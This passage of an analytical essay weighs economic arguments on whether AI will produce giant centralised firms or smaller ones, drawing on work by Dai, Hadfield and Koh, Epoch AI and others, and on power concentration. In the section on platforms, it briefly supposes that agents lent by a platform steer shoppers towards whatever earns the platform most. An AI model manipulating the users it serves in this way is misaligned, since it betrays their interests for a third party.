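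They reply that the first force assumes a lasting human advantage, which their definition of advanced AI rules out. They accept the second, but think an economy limited by the speed of light could still be far more centralised than today's. They leave the third mostly to politics. They also acknowledge that centralisation might not rise steadily, since local decisions can work better in turbulent periods. In the abstract of the book chapter, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that AI "can shift" the best place for control, which is slightly more cautious than "shifts" in the abstract of the September 2025 draft.

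### Firms that learn faster and spread wider

Hadfield and Koh don't present a new model of firm size, but they observe that many obstacles to a firm's growth seem to be specific to humans. People communicate slowly, know more than they can say and often dislike work, while developers can in principle design AI agents that share information almost instantly and don't shirk. They also stress that nobody can yet be sure what an AI agent is really trying to achieve, so they don't take these advantages for granted.

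One way AI can create economies of scale is through what Hadfield and Koh call an automation feedback loop. AI agents generate data as they work, and the firm trains them on that data to make them better at the job. Human workers also learn from experience, but Hadfield and Koh think AI agents can keep improving with far more data than a person could absorb. The firm can then copy each improvement to all its agents.

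Suppose one insurer's agents handle 100,000 claims a month and a rival's handle 1,000, and every tenfold increase in claims cuts the cost of handling one by 10%. If the rival's cost is $10, the larger insurer's is $8.10. The larger insurer can charge less, win customers and collect more data. But its next 10% saving would require a million claims a month, so the strength of this feedback loop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra data fades. Hadfield and Koh suggest that the benefit may fade more slowly than it does when firms use data only to improve predictions, but they don't measure this.

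It also matters who keeps the data. If both insurers rent their agents from one AI company that learns from all its customers, the small insurer benefits from the large one's claims data. The AI company then has the economies of scale, and the insurers may stay as they are. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts a similar outcome, in which a few suppliers of AI models and computing grow very large while the firms that use them break into smaller ones.

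Hadfield and Koh also see two sources of economies of scope. The first is transfer learning, in which training for one task improves performance on another. For example, an AI that has learned to schedule hospital staff may need little extra training to schedule airline crews. The second is that AI could make it cheaper for one organisation to maintain many unrelated capabilities.

They connect both to an earlier model in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023). Each firm in that model holds scarce capabilities that help it compete in various markets. Firms can merge to pool their capabilities, split to divide them, or acquire unused ones. An industry structure is stable when no such move would be profitable. The paper calculates upper and lower limits on the size of the largest firm in a stable structure, and finds that both limits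 jump as markets come to value more of the same capabilities.

They had internet conglomerates in mind, but Hadfield and Koh apply the result to AI. They describe an economy that shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones, each active in a wide range of industries.

Random networks roughly illustrate how a gradual change can have a sudden effect. Consider a network of 10,000 markets linked at random, where a link between two markets means that one firm would gain by serving both. As the average number of links per market rises from half to one and a half, the largest connected group grows from a few dozen markets at most to about 58% of all the markets. If firms did grow along such links, small advances in transfer learning might change little for years and then set off a wave of mergers.

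The prediction that transfer learning would favour broad firms depends on firms owning the capabilities they use. Wernerfelt (2021), in *Diversified firms*, argues that firms enter several industries to make full use of resources that are hard to trade in fractions. A company with an excellent logistics team but only enough work to fill half its week may find it easier to enter a second business than to hire the team out for the other half. AI is unusually easy to trade in fractions, because suppliers can sell it by the task. If a hospital and an airline can both rent the same scheduling system, they don't need to merge to share it. Transfer learning would therefore favour broad firms mainly where the valuable capability is hard to rent, perhaps because it depends on a firm's private data.

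Evidence from before advanced AI is mixed. Hoberg and Phillips found in *Scope, Scale, and Concentration* that American firms had widened their range of activities over thirty years. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), however, attributed much of the rise in industry concentration to specialised firms in *Rise of Specialized Firms*.

### From larger firms to a single system

These economists all describe ways AI could make firms larger or broader, but none concludes that one system should run everything. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect "significantly more centralization" but don't expect every decision to be centralised. Goldfarb doubts that their model of a firm supports broad conclusions about Hayek and command economies.

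Dai's conclusion requires central control to remain beneficial at every size up to the whole economy. Using a constant λ comes close to assuming this. If λ is high enough to justify a chain of cafés and *K* keeps pace with *N*, the formula supports the chain's continued expansion, even into shipyards. Allowing λ to vary changes the result. Suppose λ is 1.8 between the cafés and a bakery, 1.02 between the cafés and a shipyard, and the threshold is 1.2. The condition then supports buying the bakery but not the shipyard. Whether AI would find large gains from coordinating nearly everything is a factual question, and the model assumes an answer through its choice of λ.

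Central ownership also doesn't require a single AI. One company could own a hundred cafés and run them with several different AI systems. One reason to do so, according to Hadfield and Koh, is that copies of one agent may make the same mistake at the same time.

Customers would also have more choice with a few very broad firms than if one system ran all production. Hadfield and Koh point out that large firms need not have market power. Three conglomerates that each sold groceries, furniture and insurance could compete in all three markets, and customers who disliked one could go to another.

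## The argument that AI makes markets cheaper and firms smaller

Dai and Patel both discuss using AI inside the firm, but the same AI could also find outside suppliers, bargain with them and check what they deliver. In Coase's theory, a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out through the market. AI would therefore make firms smaller if it cut the cost of using markets more than the cost of organising work internally.

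Suppose a furniture maker wants its assembly manual translated into Polish and can use either an employee or an agency. The translator's time costs the same either way. Scheduling, supervising and checking the employee's work costs another $600, while finding the agency, agreeing terms and checking the result costs another $900.

| | Coordination cost inside the firm | Coordination cost in the market | Cheaper option |
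|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $600 | $900 | Inside |
| AI cuts both by 80% | $120 | $180 | Inside |
| AI cuts inside by 50%, market by 80% | $300 | $180 | Market |
| AI cuts inside by 80%, market by 50% | $120 | $450 | Inside |

Showing that AI makes markets much cheaper isn't enough, because if internal and market costs fall by the same percentage, however large, the cheaper option is still cheaper. If the internal cost halves, the market cost has to fall by more than two-thirds before the firm should go to the agency.

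Equal percentage cuts narrow the gap, though, from $300 to $60 in this example, so a smaller difference in production costs can determine which option is cheaper. Suppose the agency's staff translate manuals all day and can do the translation for $100 less than the furniture maker's own employee. Before AI, the furniture maker still saves $200 by using its employee. After an 80% cut in both coordination costs, it saves $40 by hiring the agency. Outside specialists often produce more cheaply, so even an equal fall in coordination costs could move a good deal of work out of firms. Where the firm produces more cheaply, it would move work into the firm.

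### What AI agents do to the cost of using a market

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, examine what happens to markets when AI agents search, negotiate and make contracts for people. Coase's transaction costs include those of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and Shahidi and colleagues think agents could do all of these jobs at very low marginal cost. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025), in workshop slides with the same title, explain that this is because many transaction costs are labour costs. They cite Kurt Vonnegut's essay about buying envelopes for an exception, since people sometimes enjoy running the errand themselves.

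An agent can request and compare quotes from many suppliers at once, where a person would stop after three or four. In bargaining, people settle partly because their time is scarce, while an agent is limited by computing power. It could hold dozens of negotiations in parallel and start them early, for example in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. Agents might also make it worthwhile to negotiate purchases that are too small to justify it today.

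Agents might also make better kinds of market practical. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching students to colleges that could also match people to jobs. Each applicant applies to her favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants so far and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This continues until every applicant has a place or has run out of employers. At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. But the procedure requires everyone to rank their options, and nobody can sensibly rank 5,000 jobs. An agent might rank them for an applicant using a paragraph about what she likes. Managers spend much of their time deciding who should do what, so a market that made these decisions well would take over some of the work firms now do.

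Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems, such as congestion. Suppose an employer gets 50 applications for a job and spends ten minutes on each, or a little over eight hours. If AI agents then make applying almost effortless, the employer might get 2,000. Even if AI cuts the employer's time to half a minute per application, screening would take nearly seventeen hours. A charge for each application would discourage most of them, and the web company Cloudflare already lets site owners charge AI systems for visiting their pages.

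Sellers may also make prices harder to compare as buyers get better tools for comparing them. Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the internet arrived, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them. Where products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because buyers who find a close match care less about the alternatives.

Verifying identity is also a problem. If an agent can pass for a person, one person can pose as a thousand customers or reviewers. Platforms can require a login, but a banned user can open another account. Stronger systems, such as one that scans irises to confirm that each account belongs to a different human, would need very wide adoption to work. A firm already knows who its employees are, so some of the new costs fall more heavily on markets than on coordination inside firms.

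The chapter's claims about firms are more cautious than its title. It predicts "significant shifts in the traditional make-or-buy boundaries", meaning the line between what firms produce themselves and what they buy, but doesn't predict that firms will get smaller. It deals mainly with consumers and online platforms, and it sets aside AI that surpasses people at everything, which is closer to what Dai had in mind.

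Shahidi and colleagues also describe how large platforms could benefit. Shoppers might bring their own agents or use agents lent by the platform, which the economists compare to rented bowling shoes. A lent agent has detailed information about the platform but may steer the shopper towards whatever earns the platform most, and a platform could shut out every other agent. The chapter discloses that Andrey Fradkin, one of the five economists, works for Amazon, and states that the views aren't the company's.

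### Costs that grow with tasks instead of links

*The Headless Firm* predicts smaller firms, at least in some industries. It starts from the cost of connecting many separate suppliers. If every supplier connects directly to every other, the links multiply as they do between people in a firm, and the 101st supplier has to set up 100 of them. If they all use one protocol, an agreed format for requests and replies, the new supplier connects only once. The main example is the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 for linking AI models to outside tools.

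Software companies have tried this before by splitting large programs into separate services. They found that keeping the services compatible often cost more than the split saved. For example, one service might count anyone who had asked for a quote as a "customer", while another counted only people who had paid. *The Headless Firm* argues that language models can resolve many such mismatches because they process a request's meaning as well as its format.

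The resulting structure looks like an hourglass. At the top, an interface works out what the user wants. In the narrow middle, the protocol passes on requests and enforces rules. At the bottom, many small specialised agents compete to do the work. Once connections are cheap, most of the remaining cost lies in checking results, which grows with the number of tasks. For a task that uses *k* suppliers, the cost of checking is

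*bk*^γ + *dqk*²

where *b* and *d* are constants and *q* is the share of the suppliers whose work has to agree with one another's. The left-hand term covers checks on each supplier separately. It grows slowly if γ is below 1, which requires tests that people can reuse from one task to the next. The right-hand term covers checks between suppliers.

If *b* and *d* are both $1 and γ is 0.5, checking four suppliers' work costs $2 when the work is independent and $18 when all of it has to agree. With sixteen suppliers, the costs are $4 and $260, and even at *q* = 0.1 the cost is $29.60. A market of small agents is therefore well suited to writing sixteen separate product descriptions, but not to handling sixteen parts of a bank's ledger. *The Headless Firm* excludes core ledgers and safety-critical control systems for this reason.

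The condition given for the hourglass failing, that *q* grows in proportion to the number of suppliers in the whole market, is wrong. *q* is a share, so it can't exceed 1, and the squared number counts only the suppliers on one task. A market with a million suppliers could stay cheap if each task used three of them. The danger comes from tasks that need many suppliers whose work has to fit together.

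A large company can use the same protocol to connect its own departments, so cheap connections alone don't favour markets. *The Headless Firm* acknowledges that AI also cuts costs inside firms. It discusses a 1967 model by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which each layer of management passes on only part of what top management intended. If 90% survives each layer, 66% survives four layers. If AI raises the figure to 99% per layer, 96% survives four layers, so the firm can add more layers and grow.

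The prediction therefore depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. *The Headless Firm* predicts that AI will make firms larger where knowledge is fairly stable, as in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing. It predicts that firms will break up in medicine, law, compliance and software, where knowledge changes faster and outside specialists can keep up with it more cheaply. If following every change in payroll tax costs $500,000 a year, a specialist with 200 clients can do it for $2,500 per client, while a company working alone pays the full $500,000.

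This argument works against an ordinary large company, but less well against the giant that Dai imagined, because a single firm that had absorbed all 200 clients would also pay the $500,000 only once. Specialists would keep two other advantages that *The Headless Firm* claims for them, which are that they can update their systems without waiting for the rest of a large organisation and that customers can drop the bad ones. Shah made a similar objection to Dai. He said that the divisions of one giant firm no longer compete with outsiders, so the firm loses what it could learn from watching companies succeed or fail at the same task. He guessed that the loss would be small.

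Even where the hourglass forms, several things could bring back large firms:

- Whoever runs the protocol layer might take control of identity, reputation, prices or the choice of supplier, and become a gatekeeper.
- Users might find an interface that keeps changing so tiring that they prefer one company's familiar product.
- Somebody has to bear the cost of mistakes. If an agent makes a $5 million error on one contract in a thousand, the expected loss is $5,000 per contract, however little the computing costs.

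*The Headless Firm* calls that last cost a permanent floor, but it depends on the error rate and falls to $5 at one mistake in a million. The more serious possibility is that a gatekeeper also takes on liability for everything that passes through it, which would give customers a second reason to deal with one large intermediary. *The Headless Firm* already expects a few enormous companies to route the work alongside the many small agents, with medium-sized firms squeezed between them.

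Tassilo Klein and Sebastian Wieczorek, who wrote it, declare a conflict of interest because they founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for businesses using AI agents. They acknowledge that they assumed γ is below 1 instead of deriving it, and that they haven't tested the prediction about firm size against data. Their early evidence consists of anecdotes, such as developers connecting new tools quickly through the Model Context Protocol.

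### Work that somebody has to answer for

Some work may stay where it is even if an outsider could do it cheaply and connect easily. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes two boundaries that usually coincide. The interface boundary is where a user asks for work and software routes it. The accountability boundary is where somebody keeps the evidence, reviews the result, signs it and defends it if it is wrong. AI agents can move the interface boundary to another company without moving the accountability boundary.

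The accountability boundary depends on how much it costs to check the output and whether someone else can take responsibility for it. Figures read off invoices are cheap to check, and a supplier can take the blame for errors, so a firm can buy that work from outside. An audit opinion is expensive to check and must carry a particular accountant's name, so her firm keeps the evidence and review. Many jobs combine both kinds of work. A law firm might let an outside service produce first drafts but keep control of what it files in court.

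Hydari and Muzaffar also identify a cost, which they call rule debt, that builds up when companies hand work to outside agents. For example, the returns department might tell its agent to approve refunds under $200 without asking, while the web shop tells another agent to stop at $100. Both rules exist only in the instructions given to the agents. Nobody owns them, tests them or compares them with the company's policy, and the company eventually has to find and reconcile them all. In Coase's terms, this is a cost of using the market, and it will probably be missing from the estimates firms rely on when they decide to outsource.

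A companion article, *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026), considers companies that sell specialised AI products for fields such as accounting and law. Their customers used to buy a complete package because fitting the parts together themselves cost too much. According to the article, a general-purpose agent can now do the fitting, which encourages these companies to give up their own interfaces and sell their expertise through the agent. But the agent's owner can then build a rival service, send customers elsewhere, or learn from the traffic which functions are worth copying, and an open protocol does not prevent any of this. OpenAI launched plugins in 2023, with the software company Wolfram among the participants, and later chose to withdraw them.

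Neither paper measures how much work stays inside firms because of accountability. Farooq Muzaffar is also at a company, Ensi.ai. The need for a responsible party limits how far firms can break up but does little to determine how big they should be. Two partners can sign an audit opinion, and with AI they might serve many more clients. A large client may still prefer an auditor with enough money to pay for a serious mistake.

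### Many services or one agent

The AI itself might also consist of many specialised parts. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model in which general intelligence comes from a large and growing collection of services that each perform particular tasks. Some of these services develop new ones, such as one that reads Ottoman tax registers for a historian when no existing service can.

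Drexler's slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), argue that research and development is a set of tasks, and that AI can automate tasks, including those involved in making better AI. So AI can improve very quickly without any single agent that rewrites itself. In his phrase, "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". Self-modifying agents would become easier to build but less useful, because the services could already do what people wanted. He also thought that separate services could compete with and check one another.

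CAIS is a model of how AI systems fit together, and it leaves open whether one company owns every service or many companies own one each. CAIS matters here because Dai's argument depends on workers having the same aims, which services built for different tasks may not have. A routing service trained to minimise delivery time might overstate how urgent its parcels are, while a loading service trained to prevent breakages might slow everything down. Shah argued more generally that agency problems between services would probably persist.

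Dai therefore expected competition to favour a unified agent. He thought an agent that strongly modified itself would improve faster than a collection of services with the same resources, because it could do the research without agency costs. Shah found this competitive pressure plausible but thought it didn't address the main argument for CAIS, that services looked more technically feasible than AGI. That argument has weakened since 2019, as developers have had great success with general models.

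The pressure also depends on how much is lost to the conflicts. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argues that the losses from imperfect agents are usually modest, and that a twelve-year-old monarch isn't obviously worse off with cleverer advisers. Conflicts between services might be easier to manage than conflicts between people, because developers know what they trained each service to do and could adjust it. If so, a unified agent would gain little by removing them.

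Some people who expect AGI reject the comparison between firms and markets. They argue that people trade and sign contracts because they can't merge their minds or copy each other's skills. Copies of an AGI might do both, and then they would no more need prices than the two halves of a brain do. On this view, the economists have to explain why AIs would stay separate enough to trade.

Sceptics answer that sharing knowledge is harder than copying a file. A model can take in only so much text at once, so copies that share everything they learn soon reach that limit. Retraining the model would avoid the limit, but new learning can overwrite old. Defenders of the unified view reply that a summary is usually enough. They argue that most people become competent in a new job within about three years, and that much of what they learn is general skill an AGI would already have. The central disagreement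 is whether the economy produces important new situations faster than one system can learn to handle them.

But using copies of the same model isn't enough to replace the market, because the copies may work for different people. Suppose a buyer and a seller both rent the same model. The buyer tells her copy that she would pay up to $9,000 for a used van, and the seller tells his that he would accept $7,000. The copies could share all their information instantly, but if they are intent-aligned, neither will disclose its client's figure.

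## The argument that differences in AI capability matter more than coordination

Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, objected to Dai's argument in the discussion under *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing her work. If firms and countries all had equally good AI, copies of an AGI might make all of them cheaper to run, but it isn't obvious why one should end up controlling the rest. Similarly, the buyer and seller of the van had equally good AI, so neither could easily outwit the other.

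A commenter complained that the profile left out Dai's argument, which they considered the most important one about economic dominance. Hadshar replied that she was fairly unsure Dai was right, citing Drexler's services, the way AI is developing today, and the chance that a single system would be less creative or more prone to correlated failure, in which many copies make the same mistake at once. Even if Dai was right, she thought economies of scale would lead to extreme concentration only if combined with a big capability gap, meaning a difference in quality between the AI systems available to different firms or countries. If many countries had similarly powerful AI and learned from it that a single system would serve them best, each could set one up. She saw no reason why one country would then dominate.

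Hadshar therefore treats Dai's argument as a special case of what her profile calls outgrowing the world, in which a country or company with better AI grows until it is much richer than everyone else combined.

### What equal AI would leave unequal

Suppose two countries each produce 100 units of output, and each could raise its output by 30% by putting everything under a single AGI of its own. If both do this, both produce 130 and neither gains on the other, as Hadshar says. If only one does, it produces 130 and the other still produces 100.

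Dai was predicting the second case, in which a difference in willingness to centralise has the effect that Hadshar attributes to a difference in capability. He was also thinking of a slow takeoff, in which AI advances gradually after AGI and no project gets far ahead. The commenter gave no reason for ranking Dai's argument first, but a good one would be that it still applies when there is no capability gap.

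Hadshar's reply works if unwilling countries change their minds about centralising once they see what they lose by refusing. Centralisation may be easier to copy than a capability advantage, because a government can more easily see that its neighbour has nationalised its factories than how its neighbour trained a secret model. But it may also be harder to accept, because voters might reject central control for decades, whereas a country can close a capability gap by training a better model.

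Her point about countries also doesn't apply to concentration within them. If every country put its production under one system, none would dominate the world, but a few people in each might control nearly everything. Similarly, ten haulage companies with identical AI and large economies of scale could still end up as one company. Equal AI would only make it harder to predict which would survive, although the largest would start with an advantage.

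### How long a lead the gain is worth

An illustrative calculation puts the two advantages on the same scale. Suppose again that unified control raises output once, by 30%, and that AI progress triples effective output every year. A country whose AI is *t* years ahead then produces 3^*t* times as much as a rival of the same size. Unified control is worth the same as a lead of *t* years when 3^*t* = 1.3, so

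*t* = ln 1.3 / ln 3 ≈ 0.24 years,

or about three months. A unified country with AI three months behind would roughly match a country that had the better AI but left its firms separate. If the unified country were a year behind, it would produce only 43% as much.

Both figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table gives the equivalent lead for other values.

| One-off gain from unified control | Output grows 20% a year | Output triples each year | Output grows tenfold each year |
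|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17 months | 2.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 100% | 46 months | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 900% | 152 months | 25 months | 12 months |

AI systems could improve very quickly while the economy grew much more slowly, because factories, mines and power stations take time to build. If output grew by only 20% a year, a country would need a lead of almost a year and a half to match a 30% gain from unified control. Capability therefore matters more relative to coordination when progress is fast than in the gradual transition that Dai had in mind.

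The calculation also shows that a one-off gain of 30% would leave a country far short of world dominance. If a country that produces a quarter of the world's output were the only one to gain 30%, its share would rise to about 30%. To match the rest of the world combined, it would have to triple its output while other countries' output stayed the same, which in the example takes a lead of exactly one year.

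### When the advantage compounds

Unified control would matter far more if it raised the growth rate instead of the level of output. Suppose effective output triples each year without unified control and grows 3.9-fold with it. After one year the unified country is 30% ahead, as before. After five years it produces 3.7 times as much as its rival, and after ten years nearly 14 times as much. Even if its AI started a year behind its rival's, the unified country would catch up in a little over four years.

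A small effect on growth would take too long to matter. If unified control made an economy grow 3.1-fold each year instead of 3-fold, a country that started a year behind would need more than 33 years to catch up. Growing at those rates for that long would make both economies about ten thousand trillion times larger, so physical limits would stop them long before then. Unified control could also slow growth, for instance if Hadshar is right that a single system would be less creative. If it raised output by 30% at once but cut yearly growth from 3-fold to 2.9-fold, the gain would be gone in less than eight years.

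In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell described a reason to expect faster growth. Research is hard to divide among many people because they communicate slowly and each has only a faint idea of what the others are doing. A neural network twice as large could replace two colleagues who have to keep explaining things to each other.

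Trammell illustrated the benefit of having the same mind do related tasks with a story from Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI. She had to email him about the limits of an economic model and then discuss it with him on a call. An AI could perhaps have written the email faster, but she would have had to read it and remember its terminology before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. A person can use this advantage only for as much work as fits into a day or a career, whereas a very large AI with a long memory could use it across far more tasks.

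A single owner might also avoid duplicated research. Trammell cited work by James Bessen and a co-author, who argue that new research and development increasingly takes business from earlier efforts instead of adding to output. For example, two retailers might each spend a billion dollars on the same logistics problem, even though shoppers would do almost as well if only one solved it. Trammell wasn't sure Bessen's account was entirely right.

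A one-off gain can also lead to faster growth if economies grow faster as they get larger. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) examines this possibility. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. If AGI instead leads to superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, the leader could pull further ahead and eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output.

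Suppose an economy of size 1 grows at 10% a year, and the growth rate rises in proportion to the economy's size. If unified control gives a second economy a one-time 30% gain, it starts at size 1.3 and initially grows at 13% a year. It is 1.9 times as large as the first after five years and 4.3 times as large after seven. The one-time gain produces a widening lead, even though the relation between size and growth is the same in both economies.

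But separate countries can also benefit from size if they trade with each other. In one of Davidson's examples, the whole world gets the new technology at once and the United States starts with 25% of output. The US can't outgrow the rest, because the other countries could form a trading bloc with the remaining 75%. Superexponential growth would therefore favour the largest group that trades freely, whether or not anyone controls it centrally.

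Davidson concludes that the leading country in AI could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to. He thinks a single company is less likely to do this, though he still finds it "strikingly plausible". According to 80,000 Hours, a country or company would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some gains from trade in the short term, and keep its technology from spreading. The last requirement fits Hadshar's view, because it amounts to preserving a capability gap.

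### Training once and running many copies

AI may also have an economy of scale that doesn't depend on coordination, which Epoch AI calls "train once, deploy many". A developer may train a model on tens of thousands of specialised chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. If the developer doubles its computing power, it can run twice as many copies. It can also use twice as much computing power to train the model, and the better model gets more work out of each chip that runs it, so output more than doubles. The copies don't have to cooperate, and may be answering questions from thousands of unrelated customers.

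Let *T* be the compute used to train a model, *I* the compute used to run it, and *f*(*T*, *I*) the output. Epoch AI makes two assumptions:

1. With a given model, twice as much running compute produces twice as much output. So *f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I*, where *g*(*T*) is the output per unit of running compute.
2. A developer can save on training by spending more on running the model. If it divides *T* by *x* and multiplies *I* by *x*^*c*, output stays the same, so *f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x*^*c*).

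Setting *x* = *T* in the second equation gives *f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(1, *I* × *T*^*c*), which equals *g*(1) × *I* × *T*^*c* by the first equation. Since *g*(1) is a constant, output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, so doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2 × 2^*c*, or 2^(1+*c*).

The exponent *c* measures how much running compute a developer can save by training more. At *c* = 1, ten times as much training compute lets it produce the same output with a tenth of the running compute. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If *c* is 1, doubling both training and running compute quadruples output. If *c* were 0.5, the same doubling would multiply output by 2.8, and if it were 0.2, by 2.3.

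Epoch AI gives an example with *c* = 1, in which a developer uses 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and the same number to run it. Doubling either the training compute or the running compute doubles output. Doubling both quadruples output, although total compute only doubles, from 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 operations.

Developers already make this trade-off. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on a larger model's outputs, to get a model that is cheaper to run. They can also do the reverse and use more computation while the model runs, by having it reason step by step or produce several answers and pick the best.

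Epoch AI acknowledges that the trade-off between training and running compute typically spans only a few orders of magnitude. Returns still increase even if the trade-off holds only while the ratio of the two stays within fixed bounds. But every product needs some minimum amount of computing. For example, no model can produce an original piece of text with less than about one arithmetic operation. Output per chip therefore can't keep rising for ever, and increasing returns would stop after some number of doublings.

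The calculation also leaves out changes in price. If a translation service produces four times as many manuals and the price per manual halves as a result, its revenue only doubles.

If AI systems could make their own chips, this economy of scale would cause superexponential growth. In Epoch AI's simple model of such an economy, all output goes into making more chips, and a fixed share of the chips trains better models. Each doubling of the chip stock also doubles training compute, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^*c*. If *c* = 1, the growth rate doubles. The model is deliberately unrealistic; for example, it assumes that chips never wear out.

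Training once also means that scale can create a capability gap, because whoever has more compute can train a better model. This complicates Hadshar's view that capability gaps drive the process and the scale argument describes one form of it. Suppose five developers each have a fifth of the world's compute. With *c* = 1, each produces one twenty-fifth of what a single developer with all the compute would produce, so pooling their compute would raise total output fivefold. At a tripling each year, that is equivalent to a lead of about 18 months, compared with three months for the 30% gain from unified control.

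The five developers could get much of this gain without merging the firms that use their models. One of them could train the model with the compute of all five and license it to the others.

### Who gets the benefit of a better model

Training a leading model costs far more than most firms can afford. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. A two-partner law firm can't pay that, but it can rent the same AI as a much larger firm. This economy of scale therefore favours large AI developers but not large firms in general.

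How much of the saving the developer keeps depends on its rivals. Suppose the leading model can prepare a tax return with $2 of computing, and the next best needs $4 to do it equally well. The leading developer can charge just under $4 and keep nearly all of the saving. Once the second developer cuts its cost to $2, competition pushes the price towards $2 and customers get the saving. The capability gap between developers therefore determines how widely the benefits of scale spread, which supports Hadshar's emphasis on capability differences.

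A developer with a large lead could also stop renting out its best model and use it to compete with its former customers. The two-partner law firm would then face a rival with better AI that the firm could not rent. This would lead to a giant firm much more directly than cheaper coordination would, but it would depend on the developer keeping its lead.

Trammell said that each language model has had very little "moat", or protection against competitors. Developers spend heavily on better models, but someone soon makes an even better one and customers quickly switch. This has made people worry that the business may not be sustainable. In Schumpeterian growth models, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, innovators need a temporary monopoly to recover their costs. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns a profit of $10 million a day, but only while it is the best available.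 It needs 100 days in the lead to recover its training cost. If leads last 50 days, the developer loses half its money, and some developers will eventually give up. So small gaps between models could leave fewer companies making them.

### How large the gaps are now

Leads among publicly released models have been short. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on this index for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Through June 2026, 17 more models took the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest lead since GPT-4's was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

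*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, offers two readings of the data: that GPT-4 was exceptionally far ahead when it came out, and that competition has become much fiercer since.

The count of models makes the leading companies look less secure than they were, because some models lost first place to another model from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI held the lead for 194 days with the two models. However, Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is too small to be statistically reliable.

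One such change came in June 2026, when ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index by 161 points to 160. Epoch AI periodically recalculates the index, and in the data published with its July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led again by 161.3 to 161.0. The margin of error for each model spans more than ten points. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so the 0.3-point gap is about a week of progress.

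The gap is larger for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open models were on average four months and 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11) behind the best closed models. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months.

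Some closed models are about as far behind. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2, close to the 153.4 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from six months earlier.

In the earlier example, where effective output triples each year, a seven-week lead gives 16% more output and a four-month lead gives 44% more. The assumed 30% gain from unified control falls between them. The comparison is rough because the index measures test results instead of economic output, and nobody has measured the gain from unified control. But with gaps of this size, differences in how countries or firms organised themselves could matter about as much as differences in their AI. Released models don't show the large gap that Hadshar considers necessary for extreme concentration.

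Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be wider than the index shows. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The leading closed developers also sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and the index can miss these because it covers only models with enough public results.

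In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models, could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Partners in its Project Glasswing programme were already using the model to find and fix bugs, before any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI found many of them. If so, in at least one kind of work, access to one restricted model gave its users a large advantage that a ranking of public models would not show. 80,000 Hours expects that access to the best systems could become very limited if they grow more dangerous or the market becomes less competitive.

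Small gaps could also become large ones. 80,000 Hours describes how the first project to automate AI research might set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. Rivals might start their own soon afterwards, but a short delay would put them further behind than it does today. When effective output triples each year, a project with a seven-week lead has 16% more output than its rival. If output grew a thousandfold each year, the same lead would give it two and a half times its rival's output.

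Whether this happens depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. 80,000 Hours accepts that the effect may be weak, in which case laggards could catch up. It also considers a shift from expensive training towards using more compute to run models, which more companies could afford. In Epoch AI's formula, a smaller benefit from extra training means a lower *c*, so a developer with twice the compute would have little more than twice the output.

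## How much of the cost of size comes from conflicting aims

The gain from unified control depends heavily on the third step of Dai's argument, that most coordination costs arise because people in a firm have different values. If most of the cost instead comes from moving and understanding information, shared aims alone would help much less, and very large firms would also need AI to make information cheaper to handle, as Patel expects.

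### Plans too large to explain

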